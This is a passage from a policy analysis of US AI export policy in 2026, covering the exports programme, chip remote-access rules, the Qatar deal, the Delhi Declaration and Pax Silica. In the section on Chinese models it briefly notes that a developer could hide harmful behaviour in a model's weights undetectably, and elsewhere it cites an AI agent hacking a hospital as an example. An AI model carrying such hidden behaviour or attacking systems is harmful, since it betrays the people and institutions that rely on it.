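By early December, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers. The list was only three weeks old, so it is too early to expect many sales, and when they come it will be hard to tell how many the programme caused. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the administration might end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wanted it to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy. The November list gives some support to their worry, though it does not settle the matter. Salesforce told reporters that its technology already supports government work in more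 than 30 countries, so it was already selling abroad without the programme. A fairer measure of the programme would be the number of buyers who were about to choose a Chinese supplier and changed their minds.

### The measures announced in New Delhi

Kratsios announced several additions to the programme on 20 February. Neither his speech nor the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave an amount of money for any of them.

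The **National Champions Initiative** is meant to include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package that the country buys. Kratsios said no country should have to choose between "completing the stack and developing domestic AI". The detailed rules that followed in April are narrower. A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI model only "in exceptional cases", only if this serves the American national interest, and only in its home country. An Indian developer could therefore supply the model for a package in India but not use the same status to sell in Kenya. Foreign companies face fewer obstacles if they supply data tools, security or applications. The initiative mostly sets rules on who may take part, so it may not need much of a budget. It is unclear whether any of the 33 consortia includes a national champion.

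Under the AI Agent Standards Initiative, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, is meant to help industry write standards that make AI agents secure and able to work together. In February the initiative was a promise to start work, and it is unclear how much NIST had done by December.

The **Tech Prosperity Corps** is a new branch of the Peace Corps, the government agency that sends American volunteers to developing countries. Volunteers with technical skills would help the programme's customers get AI tools working in public services such as schools and clinics. Euronews' *US Peace Corps launches new Tech Corps to bring AI expertise abroad* (2026) reported the launch three days after the speech. In December, Cravens's *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies* (2026)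 still described what the volunteers "would" do, so there may have been few in the field. Cravens, who writes about volunteering and aid, objected that they would be promoting companies. The worry is reasonable, because the volunteers' job depends on an American sale. A clinic might be better off with a cheaper foreign tool, or with no AI at all, and a volunteer could find that awkward to point out. But a clinic that has already bought the software would welcome help getting it to work.

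**New financing.** Kratsios listed four American agencies and a fund at the World Bank. They do quite different things:

| Body | What it can offer a buyer |
|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | Loans to foreign buyers of American goods, and guarantees for loans from private banks |
| International Development Finance Corporation | Investment, joint financing, credit guarantees and insurance against political risk, mainly in developing countries |
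| Trade and Development Agency | Feasibility studies and technical assistance before a project starts |
| Millennium Challenge Corporation | Grants to poorer countries that meet its standards of government |
| World Bank fund, set up by the US Treasury | Help with barriers to adopting AI |

The White House's list left out the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation and added the State Department and the Small Business Administration. The drafters may only have shortened the list in different ways, but the discrepancy does not suggest a finished plan. It is also unclear whether any of these bodies had paid for an AI package by December.

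Guterres's proposed AI fund had a figure, $3 billion, but apparently no donors. The American programmes have sources of funding but no figure, which is the better position because the Export-Import Bank already has experience in lending. But much of the American help would be loans, and AI chips are awkward to buy on credit. If a ministry took out a ten-year loan for chips that were out of date after five, it would spend the last five years paying for equipment it had already replaced.

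### Is it yours?

The programme's rules do not require the buyer to own any part of the package. Each consortium must explain who will "build, own, operate, deliver, and support" it, but American companies can fill every role. The slogan therefore describes only one possible kind of deal, and Kratsios was presumably referring to the best kind.

Suppose Kenya makes that kind of deal. It buys a data centre outright, fills it with American chips, takes an AI model for its clinics and signs a support contract. The table shows how much of this would be Kenya's under typical commercial terms.

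| Layer | Who owns it | Who can update or withdraw it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power supply | Kenya | Kenya | Kenyan |
| Chips and servers | Kenya | Kenya runs them, but the makers supply the software updates and spare parts | Kenyan, plus US export controls on resale and some uses |
| Closed model, used online | The American developer | The developer | The contract, Kenyan law, and US law that binds the developer |
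| Open-weight model, stored in Kenya | The developer keeps its rights, but Kenya has its own copy | Kenya; the developer can only stop issuing new versions | The model's licence and Kenyan law |
| Patients' data | Kenya | Kenya, if it holds the only copies | Kenyan, plus US law if an American company controls the data |
| Security and support | The supplier | The supplier | The contract, and US law that binds the supplier |

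The slogan is true of the building, mostly true of the chips, and least true of the closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers. The developer may retire the version that Kenya tested and replace it with one that writes worse Swahili. If Washington imposed sanctions on Kenya, the developer would have to cut off access, whatever the contract promised. Kenya could negotiate for a long notice period or a copy of the model in its own data centre, but the developer would still have most of the leverage.

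An open-weight model is much closer to Kratsios's description. Kenya could keep using its copy for as long as the hardware lasted, and could train it further on local languages. It would also have to do the work that a closed model's developer does for customers, such as fixing security holes and checking for dangerous answers. A country with few AI engineers might still pay an American company to do that work, but it would be better off than with a closed model because it could switch companies and keep the same model.

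Kratsios promised that American technology could keep sensitive data "within your borders and within your control". But under a 2018 American law, US authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Encryption protects Kenya's records if only Kenya has the keys. But the records have to be decrypted for the model to read them, so it also matters who runs the machines where that happens.

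### What Qatar will own

A recent deal with Qatar gives some idea of how ownership works in practice. On 23 November the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

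So at most a third of the chips will go to Qatar's own company. Even those come with American rules on who may enter the building, who may use the chips remotely and how the operator checks its customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis".

The U.S. Department of Commerce did not present this as part of the exports programme, and Qatar may be happy with it. Qatar gets a large AI industry much sooner than it could build one, and its government can still tax and regulate the data centres. But a country that can pay tens of billions of dollars has accepted foreign supervision of equipment on its soil, so a poorer one is unlikely to get easier terms for chips that Washington considers sensitive.

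### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

On the day Commerce named its 33 consortia, it also filed a rule restricting what foreign owners can do with American chips. The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but they could get round this by renting chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to prevent this. It took effect on 19 November.

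Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that if a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies on this scale, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

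The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer to reach the limit. If Kenya owned 2,000 H100s, it could rent 500 to a Chinese AI company without an American licence, but it would need one to rent out 1,000.

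The Bureau of Industry and Security has a serious reason for the rule. It argues that Chinese companies could use this computing power to train models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a ban on shipping chips to China achieves little if they can rent the same chips in Malaysia. The bureau made an exception for systems that recommend products and videos. But an owner who needs a foreign government's permission to choose customers does not have the control that Kratsios advertised.

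The second part of the rule is harder to reconcile with his speech. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. They do not need one if the receiving company has its headquarters in the United States and they report the shipment. This gives American-owned companies an advantage in countries that might want a national champion. A Malaysian company that wants to build its country's AI data centre has to wait for a decision in Washington, while Microsoft can build one there without a licence.

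Kratsios had criticised a Biden administration framework for putting partner countries in a "second tier". The November rule formally abolished that framework, which the government had never enforced and would have restricted far more countries. The rule also removed a special export classification for the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Most countries therefore face fewer formal limits than the Biden administration had planned, but the five on the new list are now in a position much like the second tier. Washington can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and further limits on chips for countries that tolerate evasion.

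The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the two policies as compatible, on the grounds that the government wants the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". They are compatible for a buyer who has no Chinese customers and does not expect a dispute with Washington. Other buyers have to consider that the rules can change after they have paid.

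### Dependence and self-sufficiency

McNeil's complaint about dependence on American suppliers, which he aimed at the UN panel, applies at least as well to the American programme. Kratsios addressed this concern in February, saying that "complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country" because the stack is so complex, and that countries that try to build it all from scratch will fall behind.

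He is right about that. The United States itself relies on chip factories in Taiwan. A country of 50 million people that refused to use AI until it could make its own chips would wait for decades, and its patients and students would be worse off.

Few critics are asking for self-sufficiency, and a government can do a lot to limit the harm from losing a supplier without making its own chips. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model as a backup, store its data in a format that other companies' software can read, train local engineers and avoid buying everything from one consortium. These measures are consistent with Kratsios's statement that the United States did not want "vendor-lock-in". A full-stack package makes the harm harder to limit, however, because a buyer that takes all five layers from one group would have to replace all five if the relationship broke down.

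The administration also takes dependence on Chinese suppliers seriously, and the executive order treats reliance on adversaries' AI as a problem the United States should help other countries escape. If a supplier's government can exploit such reliance, so can Washington, as its threats against countries that tolerate chip smuggling show. A Kenyan minister may well trust the United States more than China and still prefer not to rely too much on either.

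### The Chinese alternative

China's main offer to such a minister is open-weight models that are free to download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish some of the strongest. If Kenya runs one on its own computers, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch it off. By the test of who can withdraw the model, Kenya has more control over it than over a closed American model on a server in Virginia.

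Chinese models have drawbacks. They tend to avoid or slant subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, and Kratsios was probably alluding to this when he promised models "without embedded political orthodoxies". A developer could also hide harmful behaviour in a model's weights, and nobody has a dependable way to find it. This risk exists with any country's models, but a ministry might reasonably worry about it more with some countries than others. Free models also still need chips, and China has much less to offer there because its best chips are weaker than America's and it makes fewer of them.

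A government could therefore run a Chinese model on American chips. It could not get this combination through the exports programme, but the November rule does not appear to forbid it, since the rule covers computing power for Chinese companies and not a Kenyan ministry's use of a downloaded model. The United States would earn money from the hardware but lose the influence that comes with the model. If the administration wants to prevent this, good American open-weight models would probably help more than another restriction. The programme allows for them, and they would make the promise of ownership more believable.

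### Standards as a form of governance

Suppose a Kenyan hospital uses an AI agent to order medicine, and an Indian supplier uses another to take the orders. The two agents need a common way to show whom they act for, how much they may spend and how a person can cancel. The engineers who write the standard may have to decide whether an agent should ask a human before it spends more than a certain sum. This is a decision about human oversight, even if it appears in a technical document that few ministers will read.

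If many countries use the standard, it is global governance of AI in the broad sense. Kratsios could reply that he rejected "centralized control", and that a voluntary standard from industry is not centralized. "A voluntary standard from industry" is a fair description of what he announced in February.

According to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, the AI Action Plan told federal agencies to support export deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce who runs the programme, wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". The executive order also directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to look for foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage. These standards are no longer entirely voluntary if a loan or a chip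 licence depends on them. For now, though, a consortium can follow a comparable foreign security framework where that suits the market better.

American export conditions already bind foreign companies more tightly than anything from the UN's panel or Dialogue. The Bureau of Industry and Security will inspect data centres in some form in Qatar, and under the November rule it can tell operators which customers to refuse almost anywhere that has enough American chips. Neither UN body has these powers. The control is exercised by a bureaucracy in one capital, but buyers accept it in return for American technology and can decline.

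Kratsios wanted AI governance to serve "particular people". Americans can vote out the government that writes these conditions, but the Kenyans and Malaysians who live with them cannot. They also lack the representation they have at the UN. NIST could give them some by inviting engineers from buyer countries to help write the agent standards, which would cost little and might make other governments more willing to use them.

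## What governments signed in New Delhi

On 21 February 2026, the day after Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, India released an international statement on AI that the United States had endorsed, along with China, Russia, Iran, the European Union and the rest of the G7. During the summit, the United States also signed a narrower statement with India alone, and India joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

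### Why the counts differ

Reports differ on how many countries and organisations endorsed the Delhi Declaration, but most of the totals can be reconciled. AFP's story, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), counted 86 countries. India announced 88 endorsers because it also counted the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official text on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89, apparently because it was compiled after Bangladesh joined but before the other two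 did.

The final list of countries endorsing the declaration, which Washington supported, therefore has 89 names, fewer than half of the UN's members. Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa are not on it. Nine days before the declaration came out, 117 governments had voted for the members of the UN panel, which Washington opposed. The two counts are not quite comparable, because every UN member could vote on the panel, while the declaration was for participants in the summit.

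### Seven pillars and ten uses of "voluntary"

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than a thousand words. India organised it around seven pillars, which it called chakras.

| Pillar | What the governments mention | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI | Voluntary |
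| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research | Voluntary |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Voluntary |
| Skills | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook | Principles voluntary |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | Principles voluntary, playbook a "reference resource" |

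The governments mostly "take note" of these projects or "recognize" them. In UN practice, taking note of something means neither approving nor disapproving of it. The declaration sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty, so a government could endorse it and do nothing without breaking a promise. It comes closest to a commitment where the governments say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty".

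Some of the projects could still be useful. A Kenyan regulator who wanted to test a medical chatbot in Swahili could use a benchmark from the Trusted AI Commons, if someone had contributed a good one.

### Nothing on human oversight or the UN

In the declaration, the governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of trust and add that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". They do not use the word "safety". They recognise industry's voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". AFP wrote that the text "struck a cautious tone" on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration names none of them.

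The declaration also leaves out human oversight and human rights. It does not mention the UN, the panel or the Dialogue, though the governments promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", which could include all three. Nor does it use the word "governance", so Kratsios's rejection of global governance on Friday did not contradict the wording of the declaration that carried his government's name on Saturday.

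The speeches Guterres and Kratsios gave on 20 February do not explain these omissions, because governments had largely settled the wording ten days earlier. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. That draft was already marked "revised", and an earlier one may have contained more. India delayed the release by a day, but said this was to collect more signatures.

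### What changed after Paris

The United States had refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit a year earlier. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS. The Delhi text differs on each of these points.

| American objection | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
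|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | Signatories wanted more international cooperation on AI governance | "Further international cooperation", with respect for national sovereignty and no mention of governance |
| Inclusivity and diversity | "Inclusive" is in the title | Neither word appears, but the text supports affordable access for all countries |
| Environment | "Sustainable" is in the title, and signatories planned more work on AI's environmental impact | Energy-efficient AI, with no mention of sustainability or climate |

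Two of these changes are mostly differences in wording. The Paris signatories wanted to make AI more accessible and narrow the digital divide, which is close to what India called democratising AI resources. Energy efficiency is good for the environment whatever the motive. The change on governance is more substantial, because signatories that wanted a larger role for the UN, such as China and the EU, accepted a text that does not mention it.

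Britain's signature is harder to explain. The Delhi text has nothing on global governance and very little on national security, the two subjects on which Britain had found the Paris statement too weak. Perhaps Britain had lowered its expectations of these summits, or did not want to disappoint India.

Brookings suggests that the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That is plausible, and MeriTalk, a US news site covering government technology, noted that the text's emphasis on voluntary measures closely matched the Trump administration's views. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the panel and the Dialogue are also non-binding, and the United States objected to both. The more important difference may be that the declaration created no independent body like the panel that could later publish something Washington disliked.

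So "totally reject" appears to cover binding rules and standing UN bodies, but not joint statements. If global governance includes even loose shared arrangements for steering AI, the United States accepted some of it the next day.

### The US-India statement of 20 February

The bilateral statement is much closer to Kratsios's speech. The two governments wanted to move "beyond the paralysis of fear", according to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). They wrote that failing to lead in AI, rather than AI's advance, was a significant risk for "the free world". They also announced a "global approach to AI" that would be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", so the US evidently accepts global approaches that it helps to write.

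The statement has three priorities:

- **Regulation.** Both governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that advance innovation and promote investment.
- **The physical AI stack.** They plan to cooperate on energy, critical minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors.
- **Free enterprise.** They want to make cross-border investment and research easier, and to work together on data centres and access to AI processors.

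"Pledge" is a stronger verb than any in the Delhi Declaration, and the pledge concerns domestic law, which Kratsios wanted to protect from outsiders. But the pledge is vague. If India required safety tests for medical chatbots, it could argue that the tests promote investment because hospitals buy products they trust. An American company might argue that the tests discourage investment, and the statement doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

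### India joins Pax Silica

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about supply chains. In the Government of Lithuania's copy, the signatories encourage partnerships at every stage, from minerals and energy to chips, frontier models and software. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond together to overcapacity and dumping, and cooperate in keeping sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

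The text does not name China, but Newsday reported that the partnership is meant to reduce dependence on manufacturing centres that China dominates. Like the Delhi Declaration, the text is non-binding.

The group started with a few members and grew quickly. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 countries and the EU. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* later listed 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. Bean, who supports the project, writes that critics find it unfocused and centred on the United States, and cannot see why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He found few tangible results beyond the agreements. The exceptions included a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project, starting in Panama, to modernise ports and customs.

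### Partners by invitation

Unlike the UN, the American-led Pax Silica can include Taiwan and leave out China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no seat at the Dialogue because it is not a UN member. Pax Silica can also discuss how to keep technology from China, which would be impossible in a meeting that China attends.

The arrangement also gives Washington more power over its partners. Bean calls it a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which members share a general declaration and make separate agreements with the United States. A country that negotiates alone with Washington has less leverage than the 134 developing countries that negotiate as a bloc at the UN, and it has no vote on the outcome.

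Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, yet it is one of the five countries for which the American chip rule of November tightened export restrictions. "Trusted partners" can evidently still face restrictions that the United States imposes on its own.

A group of chosen partners works well for supply chains, because a few countries that make minerals, machines and chips can achieve a lot together. It works less well for harm that crosses borders. An AI agent from a country outside the group can break into a hospital's computers in a member country, and an incident-reporting system without China would miss many of the world's advanced models. The United States accepted this limitation when it made its narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

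### What India wanted

As the first developing country to host the series, India presented itself as a bridge between rich and poor countries. Brookings reported that S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, said admitting hundreds of thousands of people was a deliberate effort to democratise the event. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, summed up the aim as "AI for All".

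India also had commercial aims. AFP reported that it expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years and hoped to catch up with the United States and China, partly by powering large data centres with new nuclear plants. India also had reasons to improve relations with Washington. The two countries had agreed on an interim trade framework weeks earlier, and Raja Mohan wrote in *India and the United States* (2026) that the AI agreements helped to renew their technology relationship "after the turbulence of 2025".

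India does not seem to have seen a conflict between these aims. It signed a statement on free enterprise with the United States while securing China's support for a declaration on sharing AI's benefits. Brookings, with a European research centre, had recommended a similar approach to countries that cannot build every layer of AI themselves, and considered India a good example. It called this approach "managed interdependence", which means working out where a country depends on others, using several suppliers and insisting on systems that work together.

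India still worries about depending on American technology. In June its officials raised the risk that Washington might suddenly restrict AI systems that Indians already used. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had assured them that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). This was an Indian official's account of a conversation, and a spoken assurance offers little protection to a country that plans to run public services on foreign models.

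### Wide support for a weak text

Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public. Fortune (2026) found mixed feelings among people who had hoped middle-sized powers would use the summit to gain more say over AI.

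Kak is right that the text requires very little. Her inference from the American signature is weaker, because Cuba, Iran and Russia also endorsed the declaration, and they were almost certainly not trying to please American AI companies. The simplest explanation for such a varied list of signatories is that governments gave up nothing by signing.

India treated the breadth of support as the achievement. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the idea of making AI resources available to everyone in society "has been accepted by all", according to The Week (2026). Israel and Iran both signed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, which is rare for a document on any subject. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, took a position between Kak's and Vaishnaw's. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should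 build on them to develop binding ones. His view is reasonable, but it makes the declaration's value depend on what governments do next.

The United States ran into the same trade-off in June, when it needed blander language to turn its statement with India into one for an invited group of 35 countries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* keeps much of the structure but drops the phrases "paralysis of fear" and "free world" and removes freedom from the closing list of shared values. India and the United States had pledged to adopt pro-innovation rules, whereas the 35 countries "support" their adoption.

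### Follow-up by December 2026

The clearest follow-up to the Delhi Declaration is a mid-year agreement between India and Japan. In PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the two prime ministers encouraged their institutions to "explore cooperation" through the Trusted AI Commons and to draw on the Global AI Impact Commons. This is a modest start, and it is unclear how much anyone had used either platform by December.

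The same statement contains much of what the Delhi text lacked. The prime ministers supported "an international governance framework" for safe and trustworthy AI, called for joint work on testing models and welcomed the UN Dialogue. India was evidently willing to endorse such language when the United States was not a party.

India also moved closer to Washington on security. In mid-November, India, the United States and eight other Pax Silica partners agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* gives the agreement's full name as the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories make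 up well under half of the group's membership.

The summits will continue. One is planned for Geneva in 2027, and Japan has offered to host another as soon as it can. After the Paris summit, some European officials had told CSIS that they might ask to end the series and concentrate on existing commitments, including the UN panel.
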